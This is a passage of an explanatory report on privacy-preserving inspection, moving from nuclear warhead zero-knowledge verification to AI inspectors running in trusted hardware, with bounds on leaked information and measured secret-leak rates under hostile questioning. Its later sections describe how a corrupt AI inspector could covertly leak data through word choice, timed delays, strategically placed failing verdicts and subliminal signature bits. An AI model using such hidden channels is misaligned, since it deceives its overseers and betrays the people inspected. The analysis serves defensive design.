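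Using an old chip leaves some problems unsolved. A company still manufactures the 6502, so inspectors would need to show that a particular chip was old or that it matched the original design. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining it with high-resolution X-rays. Their prototype also stops measuring after a fixed number of gamma rays, so without some further precaution an inspector could time the measurement and learn how radioactive the object was, which is the leak that Tolk described.

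Kowitt and colleagues object that even an old computer runs software, which somebody has to authenticate. Their own device has no computer, only about 500 simple components, such as resistors and capacitors, that are large enough to X-ray or take apart. A pulsed source fires neutrons through the object, and the faster ones reach the detector first. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so fewer arrive at the corresponding times. The circuit counts neutrons only during two agreed time windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where it doesn't. It blocks every signal outside those windows before anything can record it, and only 15 of the components carry the raw signal.

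The inspectors compare the ratio of the two counts. It was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead, and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium. The difference was about six times the measurement uncertainty. This result comes from the two days on which the neutron source ran steadily. The team has not yet tested fakes that have the right material in the wrong shape. The circuit is simple, but anyone who wants to ask a different question has to adjust or rebuild it.

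### Never recording the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a more radical solution, in which the equipment never records the secret. They explain the principle with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the buckets in each pair match, he can be fairly confident that the last two do too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If Bob counts the same total in both, the bags must have held equal numbers, but he can't tell how many marbles came from the bags.

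*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) replaces the marbles with neutrons. A beam passes through the warhead to a row of detectors, and dense parts of the warhead let fewer neutrons through. The detectors can be tubes of gel in which a passing neutron sometimes turns a tiny droplet into a visible bubble. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each tube with bubbles. Suppose the agreed total is 1,200. Where the host expects a genuine warhead to let through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles, it prepares a tube that already contains 500. If the warhead is genuine, every tube ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, the same as a tube that started with none and had nothing between it and the beam. The inspector could have predicted that result and so learns nothing about the design.

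A dishonest host could prepare tubes to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which set of tubes goes with which object, and one of the objects is a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. With one fake and one real warhead, there is an even chance each time that the host's tubes are paired with the wrong objects. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) works through a case with ten objects, in which a wrong pairing goes unnoticed 10% of the time. The host's best plan is to present nine fakes with nine matching sets of tubes. There is a one in ten chance that every set goes to the right kind of object and, if not, a one in ten chance that the mismatch goes unnoticed, so the host has a 19% chance of escaping detection. Repeating the test reduces this chance.

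Philippe and colleagues also built the system, using a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes as a stand-in for the warhead and seven bubble detectors. When they tested an identical pattern, the counts varied no more than expected by chance. Three of the four fakes they tried, including one with a single steel cube missing, produced differences that would almost never occur by chance. The fourth had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and a genuine object would look that different about 1.3% of the time. They suggest a stricter test or more repetitions for such cases. They used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

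A second physical demonstration, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, hides the warhead's composition behind a filter of unknown thickness. Inspectors can at most work out the combined contents of the warhead and the filter, which gives them an upper limit on the warhead's contents. A thicker filter makes that limit less informative.

A panel at Sandia National Laboratories examined the 2014 proposal and found several difficulties. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the test shows only that objects are alike, so without a trusted reference warhead they could all be identical empty containers. The secrecy also depends on a match. If the object is slightly out of position, its edges show up in the counts, and if the neutron source fails to switch on, the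 inspector sees the host's secret preparation in full. An honest host could lose secrets by accident. The panel still thought the inspector's last-minute choice could be valuable with other kinds of detector too.

### Why not learning is easier to trust than forgetting

With an information barrier, the machine holds the secret for a while, and the host has to trust that it is then erased. A cautious host won't let the inspectors take the machine away afterwards, in case some trace remains, so they can't examine the device that produced the verdict. By contrast, the bubble detectors contain nothing secret after a successful match. Marleau and colleagues note that the host could hand them over for testing, which would let both sides check the equipment after use.

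The amnesic inspector could use some of these methods. If the welfare floor requires every mind to be able to pause its own work, a simple program could test the pause control on randomly chosen minds without reading their memories. A filter could also strip the logs of everything except pause requests before the inspector reads them, much as Kowitt's circuit blocks signals outside its time windows.

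Verdict-only inspection works for warheads because the question is narrow. Physicists know in advance which neutron energies matter, and inspectors can compare one object with another that both sides accept as genuine. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) observes that the physical zero-knowledge systems often depend on specialised hardware and limited, one-time measurements. A community of minds keeps changing, and two communities that treat their residents well may have little else in common, so inspectors have no obvious template to compare one against. The filter could also discard the most important evidence. If someone had threatened the residents into never using the pause control, the logs would contain no overridden requests, and the threats would be in private conversations that the inspector never saw.

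An inspector looking for mistreatment in general would have to read widely and follow up on what it found. It would inevitably learn secrets, and the community would have to rely on it to forget them. Kütt and Glaser's whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes and runs on an Apple IIe. An AI inspector would need far more computing power, and therefore modern processors, whose billions of transistors nobody can check one by one.

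## How an AI inspector carries out a private inspection

A short program could search the community's logs for overridden pause requests, but it would miss threats made in private. To find those, an inspector might have to read a resident's messages, notice that her supervisor keeps bringing up what happened to the last mind who stopped working, and judge whether the supervisor means it as a threat.

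Cryptographic proofs suit the log search because a programmer can write it as an exact mathematical condition. Nobody knows how to write the question "are these minds treated acceptably?" in that form, so the designs below give it to a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, and restrict what the model can receive, release and keep.

### A model as the trusted third party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, call this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Their simplest example is again the two millionaires, who this time agree on a model and a prompt that tells it to answer "first" or "second". They also agree to limit each input to a 32-bit whole number, which leaves no room for extra instructions, and to limit the output to those two words. Each then submits a number, and both learn the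 answer.

More generally, several parties hold private data *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and want to know *y* = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) for a function *F* they have agreed on. The answer should be correct, and nobody should learn more about another party's data than the answer reveals. Secure multi-party computation has the same goal, but the parties compute *F* by exchanging encrypted messages instead of giving their data to a model that computes it for them.

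Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements for the inspection environment. *Statelessness* means that the model keeps nothing from one run to the next. *Explicit information flow control* means that data can enter and leave only by fixed routes, and that users can verify which model, prompt and limits are in force. A *trustworthy and capable model* is one that does the task as well as the parties expect. Engineers can enforce statelessness and flow control from outside, without understanding how the model reaches its answers, but they can't enforce good judgement that way, so the parties have to test for it.

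Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with an open model built into it. Users X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. The chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, a metal cage blocks radio signals, and a filter lets out only a number from 1 to 10. Today's TEEs can imitate much of this, though the researchers considered all three requirements to be only partly achievable as of 2025.

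The comparison with multi-party computation uses the example of two companies that want to know how far their customers' ages overlap. With five age bands, a company that serves only the youngest two can write its list as [1, 1, 0, 0, 0]. A small logical circuit compares the two companies' lists band by band and counts the matches. The first company encrypts the table of possible results for each part of the circuit and sends these tables with its own encrypted list. The second company obtains the keys that match its own list, using a method that hides its choice from the first company, and runs the circuit without being able to read the first company's entries. The first company then supplies the key that decrypts the final count.

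For a circuit this small, cryptography probably takes less computation than running a language model, and it comes with a mathematical proof of privacy. But the computation grows with the circuit, and somebody has to be able to express the task as a circuit. The computation a model needs depends mainly on the length of its input, and the parties can instruct it in ordinary language, but the guarantee is weaker. Shumailov and colleagues think this is partly unavoidable, since nobody can prove that a model computed the right function when the request was too vague to define one.

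A classic use of zero-knowledge proofs is to prove that you can colour a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, without showing the colouring. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, to check such colourings directly, and it was right only 35% of the time. It succeeded more often at writing a program to do the check. Current models are much stronger, but it still makes sense to leave exact checks to ordinary code and use the model for questions that need judgement.

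A language model is a long but exact calculation, so cryptographers could in principle run the whole model on encrypted records without trusted hardware, but current systems are too slow. Models write in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a multi-party system that needed about five minutes per token, and *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a homomorphic one that produced about 0.2 tokens per second. On 30 November 2026, the company Belfort released a system that runs an 8-billion-parameter model on encrypted data at two tokens per second, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). At that speed, a 1,000-token piece of reasoning would still take more than eight minutes, and an inspector may need hundreds of them. For now, practical designs put the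 model in a TEE.

### Agentic Witnessing, step by step

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, turned this idea into a detailed protocol and built a prototype, then tested it by asking whether the code behind a research paper does what the paper describes. One AI agent acts for the outside party, and another program acts for the owner of the data, which in the running example is the community. The inspector runs in a TEE between them.

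The community's agent first signs a ticket containing a one-time random number, the time and the community's public key. The ticket also limits how many questions the outside party may ask and how many requests for files the inspector may make per question. Rowstron gives 40 questions and 50 requests as examples. The random number and the time prevent anyone from passing off an old session as a new one. The limits prevent outsiders from piecing the records together by asking many questions.

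Next, the community starts the inspector inside the TEE. The inspector creates a new key pair, and the hardware signs a report that ties the public key to the measurement of the program. After the community's agent checks this report, it sends the ticket, and the hardware signs a second report that also covers the ticket. The inspector's source code is public, so both sides can check it against the report. An impostor can't pass off a genuine report as its own because it wouldn't have the matching private key.

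The community then commits to its files by having its agent hash each file, hash the list of hashes, and sign and send the result. If the community changes a file during the inspection, the hashes no longer match and the inspector stops.

The outside party can now join. The community gives it a signed token that contains its public key, which keeps strangers out, and the outside party checks the hardware report for itself. Its agent breaks a broad requirement into short questions and chooses each one based on the earlier answers. The agent signs every question along with a running count, so that the inspector can enforce the question limit.

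To answer a question, the inspector can list files, search them or read one. It has no command for changing anything, and it never receives the whole collection at once. Every file it opens must match the hash in the community's list. The community runs the search tool, so it could leave unfavorable files out of the results. If the inspector later opens a file that the search should have found, it can detect the omission and stop.

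The inspector can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" to the outside party, with no explanation. A simple filter outside the model enforces this, so a cleverly worded question can't extract a paragraph from someone's diary.

Meanwhile, both the inspector and the community keep a *hash chain* of their exchange. It starts with *H*₀, the hash of the file commitment and the ticket together. After each request *q*ᵢ and reply *a*ᵢ, they compute

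*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

Each hash in the chain depends on everything before it, so changing an early message would change every later hash. Both sides sign the chain as they go, so neither can claim afterwards that the inspector saw a different file.

When the inspector reaches an answer, it sends the answer and the latest hash to the community, which countersigns them. The inspector then signs the countersigned answer and hash, together with the question, to make a public certificate. The certificate links the answer to one session and one set of files, and prevents the community from denying that it took part. A community that disliked an answer could refuse to countersign, but the outside party would know which of its questions had no certificate.

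Finally, the inspector writes a log of the questions, the files it saw and the reasons for its answers, and encrypts it so that only the community can open it. Without the log, a community that thought a verdict was unfair would have nothing to show a court. But the log also preserves much of what an amnesic inspector is supposed to forget.

Rowstron checked a formal model of the protocol with two verification tools. The tools found no sequence of messages that would give the files to the outside party or an eavesdropper, and none that would let the community disown a transcript it had signed. Such checks cover the design of the messages, but not how well the AI judges or what somebody could infer from many permitted answers.

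The prototype audited 21 published codebases, with five broad questions about each. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes, and the program spent at least 96% of that time waiting for the language model. Per audit, the outside party's agent asked 23 to 54 short questions, and the inspector made 204 to 1,046 requests for files. Seven audits used more than 40 questions, so the example limit in the ticket would have cut them short unless the parties had split them into several sessions.

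Rowstron's computer had no TEE, so the prototype emulated one, including the hardware report. The timings should still be a fair guide, since a real TEE would add little to the time spent waiting for the model. But the experiment doesn't show that the hardware protection works.

### Where the model runs

The program in the TEE needs a language model, and Rowstron describes two places to run it. In the local mode, a small open model with around 8 billion parameters runs inside the TEE, and the files never leave. In the remote mode, the program sends what it reads to a more capable model hosted by an AI company. The text is encrypted on the way, but the company can read it on arrival. The inspected party supplies the account, so that any confidentiality agreement it already has with the company applies. Rowstron calls the remote mode a significant compromise, but chose it for the experiments,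 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because the results were better.

A software firm that already uses an AI company's model to write its code may not mind sending that company material for an inspection. But the community would be sending its residents' private messages to a company that only promises to keep them confidential, and the TEE was supposed to make such promises unnecessary.

The choice has become less stark since Rowstron wrote, because much larger models now run inside TEEs with little loss of speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same tasks on the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters, nearly thirty times the size of Rowstron's local example, ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Badly configured software caused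 slowdowns of 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they did not test whether the protection would withstand an attack, only its effect on speed.

These figures are much better than those in *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for testing AI models inside Amazon's TEEs. Its protected tests cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip.

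Some AI companies have also begun to offer remote models that they say they can't observe in use. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian company Cohere now runs its Model Vault service in TEEs and plans to publish the software so that auditors can check that it keeps no logs. *Beyond Training* found that OpenAI documented no such option, but the company announced a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. Rowstron expected services like these to make the remote mode about as secure as the local one.

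How much assurance a trusted execution environment (TEE) gives depends on what outsiders can check. *OpenPcc* describes the assurances of Google's TEE-based service as hard to verify. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) recounts a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in requests to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in TEEs.

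A large open model inside the TEE now looks like the better choice for the community's members, because their records would stay in one place and both sides could try out identical copies of the model beforehand.

### A plan that both sides sign

Rowstron's basic protocol limits how many questions the outside party may ask, but not their content. Rowstron suggests letting the inspected party approve each question in advance. *Auditor in a box* describes a more general solution, in which both sides sign a complete *plan* before the inspector sees any data.

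A plan is an ordered list of steps. Some are short pieces of ordinary code, and both sides sign the exact text. Others are requests to a particular open model, with written rules that the request must satisfy. The steps fall into three stages. The input stage checks whether a proposed question is within the agreed scope, the query stage answers it, and the output stage checks the answer before releasing it.

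In the worked example, an AI company wants to know how people use its chatbot. A user uploads a batch of her chats, and the company may ask only what percentage are about work and what percentage are personal. The box first checks that the company's question fits the rules, then has the model sort the chats. The output filter searches the result for personal details and blocks any count based on fewer than three items. The company receives the totals but does not see any text from the chats.

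The output filter can be ordinary code, so its limits hold even if the model misbehaves. For example, if the filter can print only "pass" or "fail", no run can release anything longer. The scope check is less certain where it relies on a model to interpret the rules.

The signatures provide flow governance, which Rowstron's protocol mostly leaves to the community. The box rejects any question outside the signed scope. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* specifies that both parties must sign again to change the scope.

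The design also covers records that build up over months. The box creates a pair of keys and publishes one, which the record-keeper uses to encrypt each entry as it arrives. The matching private key works only for the approved program on that chip. Whoever stores the records can't read them, but the box can open them when an inspection is due. A public ledger lists each plan, signature and verdict without the underlying data.

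This prototype runs in a real TEE, but it is only a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, and a restart may wipe everything. Nobody with a real interest in cheating has tried to break it. *Auditor in a box* also describes drafting plans as an unsolved practical problem, comparable to negotiating a contract, because a small change in a prompt can alter how the model treats records that neither side has seen yet.

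### Answers longer than one word

The parties might want the inspector to explain a "fail" in a sentence. A filter that allows only a few words would block the explanation, but a model that writes freely may repeat something private. Duddu and He designed their Trusted Model Environment for this harder case. In one of their tasks, a party submits a confidential document and others ask questions about it in ordinary language.

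The first of two stages that protect the document is a form of adversarial training. An algorithm alters the numbers inside the model in whatever way makes it most likely to reveal a sensitive detail, and the training then adjusts the model to withhold the detail anyway. Another part of the training objective keeps the model's general behaviour close to what it was before.

The second stage is an output monitor, another model from a different developer that reads each answer before the system releases it. If the monitor finds a leak, it rewrites the answer without the private part. If the monitor's judgement is garbled, the system treats the answer as a leak. Together, the two stages stopped most but not quite all of the leaks that Duddu and He tried to provoke.

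The TEE also signs hashes of the model's weights, the private input and the released answer, and does the same for the monitor's work, so an outside party can check which model produced an answer. Rowstron's remote mode doesn't allow this check, because the hardware report covers the program in the TEE but not the model at the AI company.

Duddu and He used real protected hardware (an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip), unlike Rowstron. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The protections lowered the models' scores on general tests of knowledge and common sense by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. On the document task, scores for matching the correct answer barely changed. The score for Google's gemma-2-9b, for example, went from 0.81 to 0.80 out of 1. On another task, where the model had to find what several private collections had in common, the same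 model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

The monitor took longer to check an answer (8.6 seconds) than the models took to produce it (2 to 3 seconds). Rewriting a flagged answer took another 29.4 seconds, so a clean answer took about 11 seconds in total and a flagged one about 40. Signing added roughly 0.1% to the total time. Hashing the model's weights took about a minute and was done once, at the start.

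Searching a large collection is slower. A host that sees which records a program opens can guess what the program is looking for, so Duddu and He make the model go through every record in a fixed order and take notes on the relevant ones. At 2 to 3 seconds per record, 100,000 records would take between two and four days, and they consider larger collections prohibitive. But a welfare inspection might require a full reading anyway, since the floor applies to every resident. The hardware also signs a statement that the model went through every record it received.

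### Inspecting the community

Suppose the community has 1,000 residents. Its welfare floor lets every mind pause its own work, and forbids anyone from overriding the pause or punishing a mind for using it. The community and the outside party sign a plan that names an open model, defines the questions in scope and limits the output to the four permitted answers. Ordinary code will check the pause logs, and the model will read messages and work records. The parties also agree that a single clear violation means the community fails.

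The community signs the ticket, starts the inspector in a TEE and commits to its files. Both sides check the hardware report. The outside party first asks whether the logs show any overridden pause, and the inspector answers "false". The outside party then asks whether anyone has threatened a resident for pausing. The inspector finds a supervisor's remark that minds who pause rarely get the interesting projects. This could be a threat or a complaint about somebody else's policy, so the inspector answers "unsure".

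The outside party can't ask which message caused the doubt, but it can ask a more precise question, so it asks whether any supervisor has taken a project away from a resident because the resident paused. The inspector compares the pause logs with the work records and the supervisors' messages, finds a clear case and answers "true", which means the community has failed. The outside party receives a certificate for each answer, the community receives the encrypted log, and the TEE shuts down and erases its memory.

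Nobody has carried out an inspection like this, and the parts are at different stages:

| Step | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Turning the welfare floor into questions | Hypothetical |
| Signing a joint plan | Built: *Auditor in a box* does this in a real TEE, but only as an insecure demonstration |
| Ticket, file hashes, limited file access and four-answer filter | Built: Rowstron tested them on published software |
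| Starting the inspector in a TEE with a hardware report | Emulated by Rowstron; built on real hardware by Duddu and He |
| Reading private records with a model inside the TEE | Built for small models by Duddu and He; Asad and Grunseid ran much larger models, but only to measure speed |
| Hash chain, certificates and private log | Built by Rowstron on top of the emulated TEE |
| Shutting down and erasing the TEE | Built for a simpler program in the 2024 pilot with Anthropic |
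| Applying all this to a community of digital minds | Hypothetical |

Rowstron's protocol would also be hard to apply to a community of 1,000 residents. The inspector would have to check every resident before reporting a pass, but it could request only 50 files per question, fewer than one per resident. If each resident's records took as long to examine as one of Rowstron's codebases, a single inspector would need between two weeks and two months. A thousand copies working at once could finish in about an hour and a half, and a short program inside the TEE could combine their findings into one answer, so outsiders would never learn any individual resident's result.

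## How much information a verdict gives away

An inspector that can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" can't hand over a resident's diary. But an outside party that is allowed to ask many questions can learn a lot from one-word answers, so the community needs a way to work out how much it would be giving away.

### Counting the possible answers

The usual unit is the *bit*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the inspector chooses each answer from a list of *A* possibilities, then *K* questions can produce *A*ᴷ different sequences of answers. On average, the outside party can learn at most

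log₂(*A*ᴷ) = *K* × log₂(*A*) bits.

This holds even if the outside party chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, because there are still only *A*ᴷ possible sequences of answers.

The limit also means that *K* answers from the inspector can improve the outside party's chance of guessing a password by at most a factor of *A*ᴷ. The party could make up *K* answers at random and carry on as if they were real. These would match the real answers at least once in every *A*ᴷ attempts, on average, so its chance of guessing the password without the inspector is at least 1/*A*ᴷ of its chance with the real answers.

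Rowstron gives the example of 40 questions with four possible answers each, which can reveal at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this is far too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key or the weights of an AI model. Someone who had learned 80 bits of the key would still have 2¹⁷⁶ possibilities to try. Shorter secrets are less safe. Learning 80 bits of a 128-bit key leaves about 280 trillion possibilities, which computers can search if they can test each guess.

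The 80-bit ceiling also applies only to a single session. If the community grants a new session every month with a fresh budget, the total reaches 320 bits after four months, more than the 256-bit key. A real attacker would probably need longer, because it is hard to write questions that make "unsure" and "error" come up as often as "true" and "false". Asking about one binary digit of the key at a time would take 256 questions, or seven sessions. Repeated sessions wouldn't necessarily look suspicious, since a third of Rowstron's honest audits needed more than 40 questions.

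An ordinary verdict usually carries much less than the ceiling, because outsiders can often predict it. If the chance of a fail is *p*, the average information in a pass/fail verdict is

−*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

If a community has a 1% chance of failing, the verdict gives away about 0.08 bits on average. A pass gives away only about 0.01 bits, because everyone expected it, while a fail gives away about 6.6. A rare answer can exceed the one-bit ceiling because the ceiling applies only to the average. The community shouldn't base its budget on the 0.08 figure, because a hostile outsider would choose questions whose answers are hard to predict.

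### One bit can be the whole secret

Bits measure how far an answer narrows down the possibilities, but they don't measure harm. A single bit can ruin someone's life if it reveals whether they are a dissident, while forty bits from the middle of a long encryption key may be useless on their own. Picking out one resident from 1,000 takes ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so an 80-bit budget is enough to identify eight of them.

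Suppose a hostile outsider wants to find out who wrote an anonymous pamphlet. They ask whether the writer is among the first 500 residents in the directory, then halve the remaining group with each new question. After ten questions, one name is left. Rowstron notes that an attacker could search the files for a secret in the same way.

*Adaptive questioning* means choosing each question based on earlier answers. It lets an attacker abandon an unproductive line of inquiry and use the remaining questions on a better one. Honest investigators do the same. In the example inspection, the outside party found the violation by following up an "unsure" with a narrower question, so a ban on follow-up questions would have protected the supervisor.

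Outsiders can also learn about an individual by comparing verdicts from before and after a change. If the community passes in March and fails in April, and the only change was one new resident, the newcomer is probably involved. A filter that checks one question at a time would miss this, because each verdict covers the whole community. Two outside parties could get a similar result by pooling their answers, even if each kept to its own budget.

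### What it costs to give away less

The parties can agree on all the questions in advance. If the list covers only pauses and punishments, nobody can use the inspector to hunt for a pamphleteer. But the inspector can't follow up on anything unexpected, and the community can prepare for exactly those questions. As a compromise, the parties could also approve some follow-up questions in advance, which the outside party could ask only after an "unsure" verdict. They would still have to settle who may approve or veto a question.

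They can also set a lifetime budget that covers every session and every outside party. At one pass/fail verdict a year, it would take 256 years to release 256 bits. Comparing verdicts also reveals less when they are infrequent, because many residents may come and go in between. Arms control offers a precedent. Drexler notes in *Security without Dystopia* that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, with limits on how often they could visit. With a lifetime budget, however, outsiders may have no questions left when a serious new suspicion arises. An inspector that forgets everything also can't keep a lifetime count, so somebody else must. In Rowstron's design the community could keep it, because it signs a ticket for each session.

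Allowing two possible answers per question instead of four halves the most that 40 questions can reveal, from 80 bits to 40. The parties could reduce this to one bit by moving the outside party's questioning agent into the box with the inspector. The agent would ask all its questions there, and only an overall pass or fail would leave the box. But outsiders could then no longer distinguish a serious doubt from a missing file, or tell which part of the rule the community had broken. Rowstron concluded from the trial audits that people should read the detailed findings and not rely on a one-word summary.

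Differential privacy would make the verdict partly random. In a simple version, the program reports the true verdict three times out of four and the opposite verdict the rest of the time. Any verdict is then at most three times as likely with one resident's records as without them, so it can't be strong evidence about that resident. The verdict is also weak evidence about the community. A quarter of the communities that break the rule would pass, and if only 1% of communities break it, about 97% of the failing verdicts would go to communities that had kept it. An outside party could ask eleven times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 97% of the time. But each extra answer can shift the odds by another factor of three, so repeated asking would undo most of the protection.

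Noise distorts the verdict much less when the rule concerns a large group. Suppose the welfare floor allowed up to 50 of the 1,000 residents to wait more than an hour for a pause. The program could give the same degree of protection by adding random noise to the number of residents who waited too long, and the noise would change that number by more than five less than 1% of the time. The verdict would be doubtful only for communities close to the limit. Under a rule that protects every resident, every compliant community is at the limit, because one long wait breaks the rule.

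### When the inspector writes its own answers

All these calculations depend on a short list of permitted answers. If the inspector can write freely, the list contains every text it could produce. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can convey up to about 16.6 bits with each token. In Duddu and He's experiments, a single answer could contain up to 48 tokens. At that rate, the ceiling is roughly 800 bits, ten times the ceiling for a whole session with Rowstron's inspector. Normal sentences use only a small part of this capacity, but someone who tampered with the model could make it hide information in its choice of words.

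An upper bound that high is little help, so researchers have to measure leakage by trying to cause it. Duddu and He took 250 passages from a public reading test, keeping 100 for the final trials, and used software to mark names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers as secret. They then asked the models three kinds of questions: ordinary ones, hostile ones tuned to draw out the secrets, and indirect ones that asked the model to describe a secret or spell it out. Another AI model judged whether each answer revealed a secret, even in paraphrase.

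Ordinary questions caused leaks at most 2% of the time in the unprotected models. This rose to between 6% and 12% after the training alone, and fell back to 2% or less once the output monitor was added. The other results, averaged over five runs, show how often an answer gave away a secret:

| Model | Type of question | No protection | After training to withhold secrets | After training, with output monitor |
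|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | Hostile | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Ministral-8B | Indirect | 64% | 21% | 2% |
| gemma-2-9b | Hostile | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| gemma-2-9b | Indirect | 49% | 34% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Hostile | 59% | 21% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Indirect | 66% | 19% | 3% |

This is a large improvement, and the test was harsh in one respect, because Duddu and He knew the secrets when they tuned the hostile questions. But if each hostile question had an independent 3% chance of success, 40 of them would have about a 70% chance of extracting at least one secret.

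The protections also worked unevenly. On a task where the model searched a private database, training raised gemma-2-9b's leakage on indirect questions from 67% to 89%, and the monitor then cut it to 5%. On a task that compared several private collections, the monitor missed a quarter of the leaks from OLMo-2-7B.

The true rates may be higher than the measured ones. Duddu and He say they could count only the secrets their software had marked. The judge and the monitor were also the same model, Qwen3-8B, so they may have missed the same leaks. In a welfare inspection, the most dangerous secret might be a resident's opinion of a supervisor, which software that looks for names and dates would not mark.

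A filter for fixed verdicts avoids this problem, because it doesn't need to understand what is secret.

### Leaks outside the answer

Even a perfect filter on the inspector's words would not stop its response times from leaking information. When Rowstron's inspector answered six simple questions about its own code, the answers took between 16 and 126 seconds, and those that needed more requests for files generally took longer. An outsider who timed the answers could tell roughly how much searching the inspector had done. A corrupt inspector could leak much more by choosing its delays. If it could produce 1,000 distinguishable delays, each would carry about ten bits, and 40 answers would carry about 400 bits on top of the 80 in the answers themselves.

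Rowstron suggests making every answer take a fixed time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours, whereas the slowest trial audit took 85 minutes. Duddu and He instead make the model write the same number of tokens every time and then remove the padding.

In tests, reading the database in a fixed order made it much harder for the host to learn what the program was looking for. An observer who saw which records an ordinary search opened could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time. This fell to 5% when the model read every record in order.

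The length of a file can reveal information too. Rowstron's protocol gives the outside party a copy of the inspector's encrypted log. The outside party can't read it, but encryption doesn't normally hide a file's length, and a long log suggests that the inspector found a lot to discuss. Padding all the logs to the same length would fix this.

If the inspector crashes only when it opens a certain kind of file, an "error" verdict suggests that the community has such a file. The parties could hide this by reporting every error as a fail, but then an honest community would sometimes fail because of a software fault.

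A corrupt inspector could also misuse the verdict. Suppose its maker secretly wants to know whether the community is developing a certain technology. The inspector could fail the community if it is developing the technology and judge honestly otherwise. The community might win an appeal, but by then the maker would have its answer. The leak stays within the one-bit limit, but the community didn't agree to release that bit. Over a year of monthly inspections, the inspector could send a number from 1 to 12 by choosing which month to fail the community.

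### The message in the signature

The signature that protects a verdict from tampering can also carry a hidden message. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this while studying sensors for arms control treaties. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), he recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many of a field's 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without showing which ones.

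Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, describes an American plan to use giant trucks to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign that single bit and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. If the sensor could secretly send ten more bits, they could identify its silo, and the Soviet Union would know which silos to target.

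*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how this could happen. The Americans have a key that decrypts each message, which lets them check that it contains only the agreed report. But the sensor's designers have secretly given it two encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text, so the Americans see exactly what they expect. The Soviets work out which key the sensor used, and read one as 0 and the other as 1. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel* and showed that detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

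According to ScienceBlogs (2018), experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) thought the trick would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost, not the flaw. Some of the history is uncertain. Simmons wrote one account about twenty years later, with illustrations based on notes he could no longer understand, and a reader of the blog suspects that he named the wrong missile.

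It is well established that a dishonest signer can hide information in a signature. Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so a single message has a huge number of valid signatures. The signer can keep generating them until one contains the right pattern, which takes about a thousand attempts for ten bits. Simmons reported that by 1998 popular schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits in a signature. At 200 bits each, 40 signed verdicts could carry 8,000 hidden bits, a hundred times Rowstron's ceiling.

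Anderson recommends a signature scheme with no random choice, such as RSA. Rowstron's inspector uses Ed25519, whose standard rules also leave the signer no choice, but nobody can tell from a signature alone whether the signer followed them. The community would have to read the signing code and use remote attestation to check that the inspector was running it. It would also have to check how the inspector creates its keys, because a new public key is another random-looking number that could conceal a message.

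If a leak of this kind occurred, the community might never find out. Jonathan Millen, an expert on hidden channels, told MIRI, an AI research institute, that such thefts can go unnoticed because the original data stay in place. Millen's only evidence of real attacks before 1999 was a workshop statement by Robert Morris, once chief scientist of a computer security centre within the NSA, who refused to say more.

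### Several inspectors and one vote

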